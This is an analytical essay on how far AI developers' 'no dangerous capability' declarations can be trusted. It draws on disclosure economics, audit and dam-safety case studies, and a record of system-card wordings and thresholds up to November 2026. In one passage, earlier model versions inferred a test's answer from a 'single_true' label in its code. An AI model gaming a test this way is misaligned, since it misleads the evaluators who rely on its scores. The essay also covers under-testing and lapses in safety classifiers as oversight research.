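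Grossman shows that a warranty can replace disclosure when buyers cannot check a claim about quality but can see whether the product breaks. A seller who offers less than full coverage reveals that he expects breakdowns. Warranties work poorly for catastrophic harm from AI because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns, and most victims would not be its customers. Grossman's basic model also assumes that only quality affects the chance of a breakdown, but the chance of AI misuse depends heavily on the users.

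### A truthful test designed to reassure

A developer that reports every result truthfully can still influence the verdict by choosing which test to run. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow modeled this in their 2011 paper "Bayesian Persuasion". In their model, the sender designs an investigation before knowing what it will find, the receiver knows exactly how the investigation works, and the sender cannot hide or alter the result.

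Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous and will permit release only if the chance after testing is at most 10%. Without a test, it refuses. The developer wants permission as often as possible, so it chooses a test that never flags a harmless model and misses as many dangerous ones as the regulator will tolerate. If *m* is the proportion of dangerous models that the test misses, the probability that a cleared model is dangerous is:

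**0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8)**

The share of cleared models that are dangerous is 10% when *m*, the share of dangerous models that the test clears, is about 0.44. If 180 of 900 models are dangerous and 720 are harmless, the test clears all the harmless models and 80 of the dangerous ones, so 80 of the 800 cleared models are dangerous. The developer gets a negative result about 89% of the time, compared with 80% with a perfect test.

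The regulator knows all this and permits release anyway, because a cleared model just meets its standard. But the developer receives the whole benefit of the testing. A cut-off of 10% means that the regulator considers releasing a dangerous model nine times as bad as holding back a harmless one, so the harm from the 80 dangerous models cancels out the benefit of the 720 harmless ones. The regulator does no better than if it had refused every release.

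A stricter standard forces the developer to choose a better test. If the cut-off is 5%, the test can miss at most about 21% of dangerous models, and the developer gets a negative result about 84% of the time. The developer also needs a better test if the regulator starts from a higher estimate. Under the original cut-off, if the regulator starts at 10% or below, the developer already has permission and no reason to test.

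Outsiders seldom know how often real developers' tests miss dangerous models, although this analysis assumes they do. A regulator who wrongly believed that the test above missed only 10% of dangerous models would put the probability that a model is dangerous after a negative result at about 2.4%, when it was really 10%. Such uncertainty can leave outsiders worse off than Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory predicts.

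Some evidence also suggests that developers don't design every test to reassure. Anthropic's low threshold on its virology questions is the opposite of what this theory predicts, though the high threshold on its DNA-design test fits the theory better. A company could also end up with reassuring tests unintentionally. If staff investigate and replace tests that raise false alarms but never learn which dangerous models their tests missed, specificity will tend to improve but sensitivity may not.

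### Choosing not to look

A duty to publish every result may not solve the problem of selective reporting, because it can discourage testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, because the duty changes what buyers infer from silence.

Requiring developers to publish all their test results can give them a reason not to test. Suppose a regulator permits release if the probability of danger is at most 30%. A developer can test its model at little cost, and the test is equally likely to put that probability at 5%, 20% or 50%. If publication is voluntary, a developer that doesn't test cannot prove that it didn't test. The regulator suspects that it found 50% and hid the result, so it refuses permission. The developer therefore tests, and gets permission two times out of three. Now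 suppose the law requires developers to publish all results, and they obey. If a developer publishes nothing, the regulator knows that it didn't test, so it uses the average of 25% and permits release every time.

This is the reverse of Dye's problem, in which a manager can hide bad news because outsiders think the manager may have no information. Here outsiders assume that any developer that could have tested cheaply did so, and the duty to disclose gives a developer that did not test a way to prove them wrong. For AI, the assumption is reasonable for automated tests that take a few hours, but less so for a large trial with human participants, which a developer might skip because of the expense.

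The example also depends on how the regulator treats untested models. A developer benefits from not testing only if the regulator would approve an untested model. With a cut-off of 10%, the regulator would refuse an untested model under either rule, so the developer would have to test.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, takes a more favourable view of mandatory disclosure by sellers. In his model, sellers who are allowed to keep quiet have too strong an incentive to acquire information, because they can use good news to raise the price and hide bad news. A duty to disclose corrects this, so some reduction in investigation is an improvement. Shavell distinguishes information that only reveals something early from information that can raise value. Finding a dangerous capability can raise value, because the developer can then add safeguards or hold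 the model back. Many of the people this protects are neither buyers nor sellers, so even a developer that dealt fairly with its customers might test too little.

Shavell's conclusion also weakens when the seller starts out better informed. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best possible outcome in that case, and that voluntary disclosure may sometimes do better. AI developers usually are better informed, because their staff have watched the model during training and used it internally. A developer may therefore have a good idea of what a formal test would find before deciding whether to run one.

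Legal exposure gives companies another reason not to test for dangerous capabilities. Participants in the workshop on risk modelling thought that, without some legal protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. A company that expects a finding to be used against it can avoid having to suppress it by not running the test.

A duty to test closes this loophole, at least on paper. But the developer in the persuasion example would satisfy duties to test and to publish, even though its test missed 44% of dangerous models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the question of how governments could stop companies from deliberately under-testing, and lists ways a company could under-test: making little effort at elicitation, giving outside testers a weaker or more restricted version, skipping relevant tests, or leaving out key results. A rule that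 only requires developers to test and report would prohibit at most the last two.

*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who try to make AI systems misbehave to find their faults, suggests how testing inside a company can become weak. Testing usually comes at the end of development, when any finding may require expensive rework. One tester said that by the fifth day the boss had "subtly hinted" that the testers should let the defending team win, to avoid trouble later. A single account cannot show how common such pressure is. The study also found that companies with regulatory duties often do only the minimum that the authorities require. In one case, testers checked only whether a system produced terms on a list of restricted words.

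Economic models of AI regulation reach similar conclusions. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) finds that mandatory testing alone does not produce the best outcome for society. It also finds that adding liability for harm comes close if testing is cheap, even when developers cannot pay for all the damage they cause. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* models testing as a way to estimate a lower bound on what AI systems can do, and warns that competition between developers and badly designed policy can leave such testing underdeveloped or subject to perverse incentives. Neither model includes a developer that tests properly and then decides which results to publish, so the older theories of disclosure remain the better guide to that decision.

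### Whether readers are sceptical enough

Unravelling works only if outsiders assume the worst when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory. A sender with private information decided whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Participants earned cash based on their own decisions, other people's decisions and chance. The researchers also asked participants what they believed, to tell whether choices came from mistaken beliefs or something else.

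Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information, and their stated beliefs show that they thought it was more favourable than it was. Senders therefore benefited from withholding it. In the example of the three developers, if readers treat silence as a 35% probability of danger when it indicates 50%, the developer with the worst result gains 15 points by withholding it.

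Receivers in the experiment lacked this scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback. This is worrying for AI because readers of system cards seldom find out what a missing result would have shown. A dangerous capability can go unused for years, and even if someone uses it, investigators may not be able to trace the harm to a particular model. Regulators and professional evaluators may be more sceptical than paid volunteers, but customers and journalists have less chance to be, because they often see only a summary of the card.

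Readers also need to notice that something is missing, which can be harder in a long system card. Readers of OpenAI's o3 report, for example, had no obvious reason to ask about the harder version of its virology test. A developer could reveal such gaps by publishing a list of planned tests before testing starts, and later marking each one as reported, withheld or not run.

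## Routine negative reports in other fields

Readers of system cards seldom find out whether a negative declaration was right. In some older reporting systems, later evidence reveals at least some of the problems that existed, so researchers can count how many were declared at the time. American company accounts offer the best evidence, because thousands of companies report every year and some later have to correct their figures.

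### Internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires the managers of every public company to assess each year whether its internal controls effectively prevent or catch errors and fraud in the accounts. If managers find even one "material weakness", the most serious kind of fault, they cannot report that the controls are effective. Larger companies also need an independent auditor's opinion on the controls. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that many smaller and newer companies are exempt from the auditor requirement.

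An auditor's clean report on a company's financial reporting controls resembles an AI developer's report that no dangerous capability was found. In both cases, people with inside access looked for a serious problem and state that there isn't one. Clean reports are the norm at larger companies. According to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2023), auditors found the controls ineffective in 15.8% of their reports for 2004, the first year of the reporting system. The share was 3.5% for 2010 and 7.6% for 2022.

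Errors come to light when a company restates its accounts, withdrawing or correcting figures it has already published. *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025), by the PCAOB, the body that oversees company auditors, puts the rate of serious restatements at about 3% a year between 2005 and 2024. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) studied restating companies that they could identify as having had a control weakness while their accounts were wrong. Only 32.4% had reported a weakness at the time, and the rest had called their controls effective. Since every company in the sample had a weakness, this figure directly estimates the whole reporting process's sensitivity.

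Other researchers have found similar figures in different samples. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* summarises a later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu. *The effectiveness of the auditor’s opinion on the internal controls* (Radu and Segalin Zanella, 2022) covers only larger companies. GAO cites a study of accounting fraud.

| Problem discovered later | Share with a weakness reported beforehand | Source |
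|---|---|---|
| Restatement linked to an existing weakness | 32.4% | Rice and Weber |
| Any restatement, 2004–2010 (659 companies) | 20% | American Accounting Association |
| The same, counting only the 448 companies that ever admitted a weakness | 30% | American Accounting Association |
| Restatement by a larger company, 2005–2018 (53 companies) | 34% | Radu and Segalin Zanella |
| Accounting fraud (127 cases) | 28% | GAO |

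These samples could be misleading in either direction because they leave out companies that never restated their accounts. Reporting succeeded at some of those companies, which disclosed a weakness and repaired it before it caused errors in the accounts, and failed at others, which hid a weakness whose resulting errors nobody ever found. Rice and Weber warn that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement.

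Weaknesses are much easier to find in hindsight. In GAO's sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, managers cited ineffective controls in 93, whereas only roughly one in three managers give a warning beforehand. GAO does not claim that its sample is representative, but the difference is large.

Radu and Segalin Zanella also examined 53 companies with clean accounts, which makes it possible to estimate specificity. GAO reports that adverse opinions were 28.3 percentage points rarer among these companies than among those that restated, so about 5.7% of them had one. The auditors' reports therefore had a sensitivity of about 0.34 and a specificity of about 0.94, and a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 0.66/0.94, or 0.7. If 3% of companies will restate, a clean report lowers a company's probability of restating only to about 2.1%, while an adverse report raises it to about 16%. The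 sample is small and these figures are rough, but adverse reports seem to have been much more informative than clean ones.

### Why so few weaknesses were reported

Between 2004 and 2010, the share of auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls that were adverse fell by more than three quarters. Companies had certainly repaired some of the faults they found early on. But Rice and Weber found that companies were also reporting a smaller share of their existing weaknesses, which better controls alone would not explain. They conclude that the decline in reported weaknesses may not reflect real improvement. Auditors may also have looked less hard once the PCAOB replaced its auditing standard in 2007 with one that required fewer procedures, but this cannot explain the whole decline, because the adverse rate had already fallen to 9.7% for 2006.

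Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed outside capital, were large, or paid their auditors more for other services. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had done more work, or if the auditor or management had recently changed. New auditors may notice what their predecessors missed or had learned to accept. According to the PCAOB, just under 30% of serious restatements followed a change of auditor in the previous year, while only 11% of companies change auditors in a typical year. This implies a restatement rate of about 8% after a change and 2.4% otherwise. Companies in trouble may also be more likely to change auditors, so the new auditor did not necessarily find the error.

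In *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka used confidential records from the PCAOB's inspections of audits and found that auditors often missed weaknesses because they had failed to identify which controls they needed to evaluate. An honest auditor can make this mistake, just as an AI developer can run its tests well but leave the relevant threat out of its threat model.

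Penalties did not encourage companies to report weaknesses. Rice, Weber and Wu compared companies that restated their accounts after reporting a weakness in advance with those that restated without having reported one. Those that had reported a weakness were about 6% more likely to face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They were also 5 to 10% more likely to face a class-action lawsuit and 15 to 26% more likely to lose a top manager. The researchers controlled for the size of the misstatement, among other things, and found the same pattern when they looked only at cases with signs of deliberate misreporting. Their explanation is that managers who have reported a weakness cannot later claim they didn't know about it.

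Honesty may still have been a good strategy overall, because the study includes only companies that restated, and a company that reports a weakness early may fix it in time to avoid restating. But managers who think an error will probably be discovered anyway have a reason not to report a weakness. AI developers could have the same incentive, since anyone who later sued could use a published doubt about a model as evidence.

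Auditors have a similar incentive, because the company pays for the audit. Ho's *Study Finds Negative Impact on Audit Partners* describes research by Ashleigh Bakke and colleagues covering opinions from 2017 to 2020. After an audit partner gave an adverse opinion, the partner's clients were about 4.4% more likely to get a different partner within a year. The partner's average fees also grew more slowly, by 9% across all clients and by 18% among companies that must have their controls audited. The effects were largest when the client was important and when the opinion depended more on judgement. Partners therefore had a reason to avoid adverse opinions, though the study cannot show how many opinions they softened because of it.

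Managers of smaller companies often report without an auditor's opinion on the controls, and about 40% of these reports disclosed ineffective controls in 2022. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures* gives a rate of 37.3% for the smallest class of companies in 2025, against 3.8% for the largest. But 76% of all adverse management reports that year came from companies that had also reported a problem the year before, and 83.6% mentioned too few or poorly trained accounting staff. The Center for Audit Quality found that managers' reports of weaknesses did not predict restatements between 2013 and 2022. Admitting a problem can therefore become as routine as denying one. Similarly, a developer that "conservatively" treats every new model as having crossed a threshold may be acting prudently but telling readers little about how the models differ.

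### Reused text in annual reports

American companies must also describe their business and its risks in an annual report called a 10-K. Much of the wording stays the same from year to year. Repeating last year's text is a kind of negative report, because it implies that nothing important has changed.

Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large‐Sample Evidence on Firms’ Year‐over‐Year MD&A Modifications*, measured how much companies changed the section of their annual reports in which managers discuss results and prospects from one year to the next. Companies whose economic circumstances had changed more also rewrote more of the text, so the wording carried information. Share prices moved more when companies filed more heavily revised text, but analysts' earnings forecasts did not. Over about a decade, these sections grew longer, companies revised them less, and investors responded less to a given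 amount of revision. Brown and Tucker took this as a sign that the text had become less useful.

A weaker response could also mean that investors had stopped reading closely. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) argue for this explanation in *Lazy Prices*, using all annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014. They found no significant price movement when companies filed heavily changed reports. But a hypothetical investor who then bought shares in companies that had changed their reports little, and bet against those that had changed them a lot, would have earned an extra 0.34 to 0.58% a month over the following year. For changes to the section on risks, the figure was as high as 1.88% a month. Changes also predicted lower profits and even bankruptcies. These results indicate that the text was still informative.

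One of their examples is Baxter, a medical products company whose annual reports had changed little until the one for 2009. The report for 2008 had mentioned possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pumps. The report for 2009 warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", and used the word "recall" 50% more often. Baxter filed it in February 2010, and the share price hardly moved. In late April and early May, the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps and that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20% in two weeks. A single case chosen with hindsight proves little, but Cohen and colleagues found the same delay across the market.

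The two papers seem to disagree about how much companies were changing their reports, but they used different measures. Brown and Tucker compared one section with its previous version and found less revision over time. Cohen and colleagues counted every addition, deletion and alteration in the whole report and found that the number of edits had risen more than twelvefold, twice as fast as the length. A company can make many small edits to a long text and still leave most of it intact.

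Readers had trouble finding the changes that mattered. Annual reports became about six times as long over the period. Their tables usually show earlier years' figures next to the new ones, but the text does not show earlier versions, so investors had to compare the wording themselves. Cohen and colleagues cite one estimate that people download the average report from the SEC's website only about 28 times immediately after it appears, although investors can also get it elsewhere.

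Unchanged text was also informative. Companies that left their reports alone did better than the market expected, so in this case the routine negative was usually true. Cohen and colleagues suggest that lawsuits may explain this. Of the changes companies made, 86% were negative in tone, perhaps because most class actions accuse companies of leaving out bad news. A company that expects to be sued for omitting a problem has to alter the text when one arises, so readers can take unaltered text as a good sign. Companies lacked this incentive in their reports on internal controls, because they faced no extra penalty for failing to disclose a weakness.

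### "Nothing to declare" under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but provides no inspections to verify compliance. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year as a "confidence-building measure". The topics on the forms now include high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. For each topic, a state can tick a box to say it has nothing to declare, or nothing new since its last report.

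Many of these ticks must be accurate, since plenty of states have no high-containment laboratory or biodefence programme. But nobody checks them, and many returns are closed to the public, so an outsider can't tell an accurate tick from a careless or dishonest one. States also face no penalty for sending no form, and for most of the system's history fewer than half of the members took part. As a result, nobody can calculate what share of real programmes states declare.

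The most important known failure involved the Soviet Union, which took part in the exchange from 1987 while running a vast secret weapons programme. Western governments learned of its scale largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The forms had no question about past weapons programmes until members added one in 1991. Before then, a state could have answered every question accurately and still kept its programme secret.

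### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron-ore mine owned by Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. Brazilian rules required owners of such dams to file regular declarations of stability signed by an engineer. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company that Vale had hired, had signed the latest declaration for this dam only months before.

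TÜV SÜD's engineers were aware of the danger. The main concern was liquefaction, in which wet material that seems solid suddenly loses its strength and flows. In an internal email of May 2018, which investigators later obtained, one engineer wrote that the dam would probably fall short of the required safety margin and that, strictly speaking, the firm could not sign. He expected Vale to press them to sign anyway. The email shows that the engineers knew which conclusion Vale wanted, though it does not show exactly why the firm signed. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

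The form of the declaration made the problem worse. The engineers had calculated a safety margin and argued about which standard to apply, but anyone who relied on the declaration saw only a signed statement that the dam was stable. In the next round, about two months after the collapse, dozens of Brazilian dams failed to obtain a declaration. Regulators were tightening the rules at the time, so these failures don't show that all the earlier declarations were false. But the dams can hardly have changed much in two months, whereas engineers had seen what could happen to someone who signed, and signatures had become harder to get.

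### Negative reports that can be checked

Unlike these four systems, polio surveillance includes a check on whether it is finding cases. Sudden paralysis has several causes besides polio, and the World Health Organization expects a working system to find at least one case with another cause each year for every 100,000 children under 15. A country's report of no polio counts for more if it has found and tested the expected number of these other cases. If it has found hardly any, its surveillance is probably not working.

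The other cases act as a rough, continuous positive control because they occur whether or not polio is present. They don't guarantee high sensitivity, but they let Watkins and colleagues at least estimate how much the Australian system would miss, and readers of a "no polio" report could take that estimate into account. By contrast, companies reporting on their internal controls don't have to show how many deliberately planted errors their checks caught, and a declaration that a dam is stable doesn't include a record of how often the same engineers have refused to sign.

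### How far the comparisons apply to AI

No study has measured the share of dangerous AI capabilities that developers report. If developers' reports had the same sensitivity and specificity as the auditors' reports in Radu and Segalin Zanella's sample, a negative report would lower an outsider's estimate of the chance that a model has a dangerous capability from 20% to only about 15%. These figures are only illustrative, because auditors and AI developers look for different things with different methods. Researchers could estimate the auditors' sensitivity because they had thousands of reports and hundreds of restatements. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, and nobody has confirmed enough false negatives to calculate a rate.

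AI has no regular equivalent of a restatement, but developers and outside researchers can test an old model again with better tools, as Project Naptime did with GPT-4 Turbo, or recalculate an old score, as Google DeepMind did. If developers did this routinely for models they had declared safe, they would build up a record of how often those declarations had been wrong. The record would still leave out capabilities that nobody managed to elicit the second time.

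Penalties for misleading reports are harder to transfer to AI. Investors who lose money on one know which company published it, and TÜV SÜD had certified the dam whose collapse buried part of Brumadinho. But if a terrorist had help from an AI model, there might be no evidence of which one. Engineers also have established ways to calculate a dam's safety margin, even if they disagree about how large it should be, whereas someone suing an AI developer would have to argue about what it means to "functionally substitute" for a scarce expert.

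Brumadinho and the fees of American auditors both suggest that a checker who depends on a company will find it hard to refuse to give it a clean report. A randomised experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, is more direct evidence of this. Most capability tests are even less independent, since the developer runs them and writes the conclusion. But AI developers sometimes publish findings against their own interest, and their staff may worry about a catastrophe more than an auditor worries about a client's accounts. The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor guide here, because the Soviet government knew it was hiding a weapons programme, whereas a developer may sincerely believe a false declaration.

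Repeated wording in system cards could mean that little has changed or that staff copied the last card without much thought. The findings on annual reports suggest that readers should compare each card with its predecessor and look especially for new qualifications. But investors often miss changes in a 10-K even though they can profit from spotting them, and most readers of system cards have no such reward. Changes may also be harder to interpret in AI because developers revise their thresholds and tests between models, so a new sentence in a system card may reflect a revised policy rather than a more dangerous model.

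## How AI developers' declarations have changed since 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI wrote that access to its newest model alone would not be enough to spread weapons of mass destruction. In November 2026 it wrote that its newest model met the company's thresholds for dangerous capability in biology, hacking and AI research. Models became far more capable in between. But developers also replaced tests, reworded thresholds and built safeguards, and any of these changes can alter a declaration even if the model stays the same.

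### The record of wordings

OpenAI wrote in its 2023 system card for GPT-4 that access to the model alone was "an insufficient condition for proliferation". This statement was not based on a formal threshold, because Anthropic did not publish its first safety policy until that September, and OpenAI followed in December. In September 2024, OpenAI wrote that its model o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI argued that the model could not enable non-experts to create one, because they would still lack hands-on laboratory skills. By April 2025, it thought its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. OpenAI's verdict on novices was negative each time, but it was conceding more, which gave careful readers some warning of what came next.

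In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give a dangerous level of help with weapons, and activated stricter safeguards as a precaution. Within three months OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their most capable models might have dangerous biological capabilities. None of them claimed to have proved it. Developers had begun to treat the capability as present unless tests excluded it, instead of assuming it was absent until tests showed it.

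Hacking came later. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High, the lower of its two capability thresholds, for both hacking and biology. On 3 September, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company announced its first model at the upper threshold, Critical, for hacking. The card of 17 November for GPT-6.2 added a High rating for AI self-improvement, OpenAI's term for automating AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the relevant passages. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger also cited here as Zvi and thezvi.)

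| Date | Model | Biology | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | "on the cusp" of helping novices | could not "sufficiently succeed" at hard challenges | below High |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | dangerous help not ruled out | catastrophic capability ruled out | below threshold |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | "does not advance the capability frontier" | no threshold | "does not advance the capability frontier" |
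| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | treated as High | treated as High | below High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "treating Astra as High capability" | "meets our Critical threshold" | "does not reach our High threshold" |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 treated as reached, CB-2 not | "no indication" of novel offensive capabilities | no sustained doubling of progress |
| Autumn 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | "cannot rule out" approaching Level 1 | "cannot rule out" approaching Level 1 | not among the levels Google could not rule out |
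| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | High |

Google, in a sentence thezvi quotes, says it cannot rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, is "approaching" its thresholds for helping with cyberattacks and with biological weapons. Since a model approaching a threshold has not reached it, the sentence implies that Gemini 4 Argon is below these thresholds. Google does not state this outright, and readers cannot tell how confident it is.

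Anthropic described Opus 4.8 by comparison, writing that it does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, so readers need that earlier model's card to learn how dangerous the frontier is.

OpenAI's Critical verdict on Astra is the clearest positive in the table, but it still required judgement, because OpenAI could have defended a negative verdict on the same evidence. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, while experts supervised but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into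 the official release. It gained control of the kernel within 12 hours. Irregular, a security company that ran separate tests, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the company's seven hardest challenges. The first criterion also requires success against many systems, and OpenAI's test covered only two.

### Tests that developers dropped

When a developer keeps the same tests for years, readers can follow a capability from model to model. Saturation has made this almost impossible. In 2025 OpenAI based its finding of no dangerous hacking capability on capture-the-flag challenges. By September 2026 it had retired its internal set of these challenges and a second test, on known software flaws, because models had saturated both. Replacing them was the right decision, but it means no one can use these tests to compare o3 with Astra. Still, dropping a test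 openly is better than citing it without a warning, as Anthropic did for Claude 4 with a biology test it had already called saturated.

Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of the four biology tests for the High level. OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated and is considering retiring them. One of the two is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that people normally acquire only by working in a lab. Astra passed its 80% threshold only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised the score from 63% to 90%. OpenAI deliberately chose a rule that favours a positive result, which makes sense for a model that has learned to refuse such questions.

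A model reaches the Critical level for biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI concluded that Astra does not reach this level. Most of the evidence is new, because OpenAI retired two of its three earlier tests and added three. The test it kept asks a model to predict how well variants of a virus's shell will package. Astra scored 0.528 on it, against a threshold of 0.600, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. Astra fell further short on the three new tests. OpenAI admits that thresholds for these tests are difficult to set, and it set provisional ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

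For one of the new tests, OpenAI gives the kind of argument that a negative verdict needs. The model sees the effects of about half of a set of mutations on a human protein and has to predict the effects of the rest. OpenAI reasons that this task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly at it probably cannot do the harder design task either. The argument is reasonable, though it assumes that both tasks require the same skills.

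The results of one retired test suggest that the old evidence was weak. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and OpenAI did not tell it that exactly one would. Astra scored 0%, down from 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, against a threshold of 30%. Picking one protein at random would succeed 20% of the time, so Astra's score probably doesn't simply reflect its knowledge of proteins, unless OpenAI's scoring required more than picking the right one. Some earlier versions of the model had also inferred that there was only one right answer from a label in the test's software containing the phrase "single_true", which OpenAI gives as a reason for dropping the test.

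OpenAI had replaced its tests of AI research two months earlier, when it launched GPT-5.6. One old test was becoming saturated, and another contained problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. The new set includes 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78% on these. OpenAI wrote that this was below its indicative threshold for High but did not publish the threshold, so a reader in September could not tell how close Astra was to it. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High level less than eleven weeks later.

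### Thresholds that developers reworded

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote much of its safety policy. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company dropped radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and hacking from the list of dangers the policy covers. It also replaced its fixed safety levels with a requirement to argue convincingly that the risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic dropped hacking because its models would have passed every test. Anthropic's policy no longer had a threshold for hacking, although OpenAI and Google still had one.

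Anthropic later also narrowed its threshold for novel weapons, from giving significant help to replacing scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in its August risk report Anthropic again found that its models might give significant help, but placed them below the new threshold. Zvi worries that Anthropic now looks at only one of the ways a model could make such weapons easier to develop.

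The change to the threshold for AI research is easier to defend. Anthropic now describes a doubling in the pace of progress as a possible early warning. The outcome it fears most is a runaway process in which AI improves AI, with an effect like multiplying the resources behind AI development between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. The August report also gives readers a number to hold Anthropic to, a score of 85% on CoBench, a test in which models diagnose past technical problems at the company. Anthropic thinks that score would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. An unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

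Developers can also reword the standards their safeguards have to meet. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections that included security against the theft of its models. Just before the security standard took effect, Anthropic changed it to exclude theft by any employee who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. An outside hacker who took over such an employee's account could have the same access.

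Some rewordings are only corrections. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in its account of an earlier commitment, to match its original promise. Without the explanation, a reader comparing the two versions might have thought Anthropic was weakening the commitment.

Zvi says he takes these documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects a developer to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model that seems dangerous as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. He thinks the leading developers' decisions have mostly been sensible so far. But if he is right, outsiders can mainly learn from a declaration what the company has decided to do, and need other sources for what it measured.

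### How much companies publish

The longest reports are now the length of books. Anthropic's August risk report, which is separate from its system cards, has 186 pages. Google published a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a separate 217-page safety report. According to *Model Cards*, a Free Systems website for comparing such documents, the GPT-6 Astra card has 28,000 words. The site indexes 28 cards from nine companies, including nine from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, and one each from xAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. It includes only a selection of cards, so these counts do not measure each company's total output.

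Google's declarations have changed the most. In 2025, developers shifted from claiming that the dangerous capability was absent to claiming that their safeguards worked, which they then needed to show. OpenAI and Anthropic both outlined their filters and published some evidence of how well the filters resisted attack. Google's report at the time contained almost nothing about safeguards and did not mention that it used filters to block dangerous answers. xAI wrote that it had filters against chemical and biological weapons, but not what they did or how well they worked. Readers of the Google and xAI reports therefore had little evidence with which to check the new claim.

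Longer reports are not always more informative. thezvi found the Gemini report frustrating because it often gave scores without a way to interpret them. Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, and Argon did better every time. According to the model card, the results of adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds", but readers learn little from this unless they know the thresholds.

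Parts of the August risk report are more informative. Zvi describes how Anthropic breaks down the risk of a catastrophe from a novel biological weapon. It puts the chance that any one capable group makes a serious attempt at 1 to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5 to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each group. With about ten such groups, the range would be one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which matches the extremes that Anthropic cites. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, so readers learn very little about the size of the risk. But because Anthropic published the steps, Zvi could say which ones he considers too low, which he could not have done with only a rating of "low".

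### What later disclosures revealed

Once a developer concedes that its model may have a dangerous capability, its assurance depends on the safeguards. Anthropic's assurance of May 2025 relied mainly on classifiers, programs that block exchanges about biological weapons, and it was incomplete from the start. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that until April 2026 the classifiers had not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access over those eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had hired them, often without checks that could have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker the safeguards were for.

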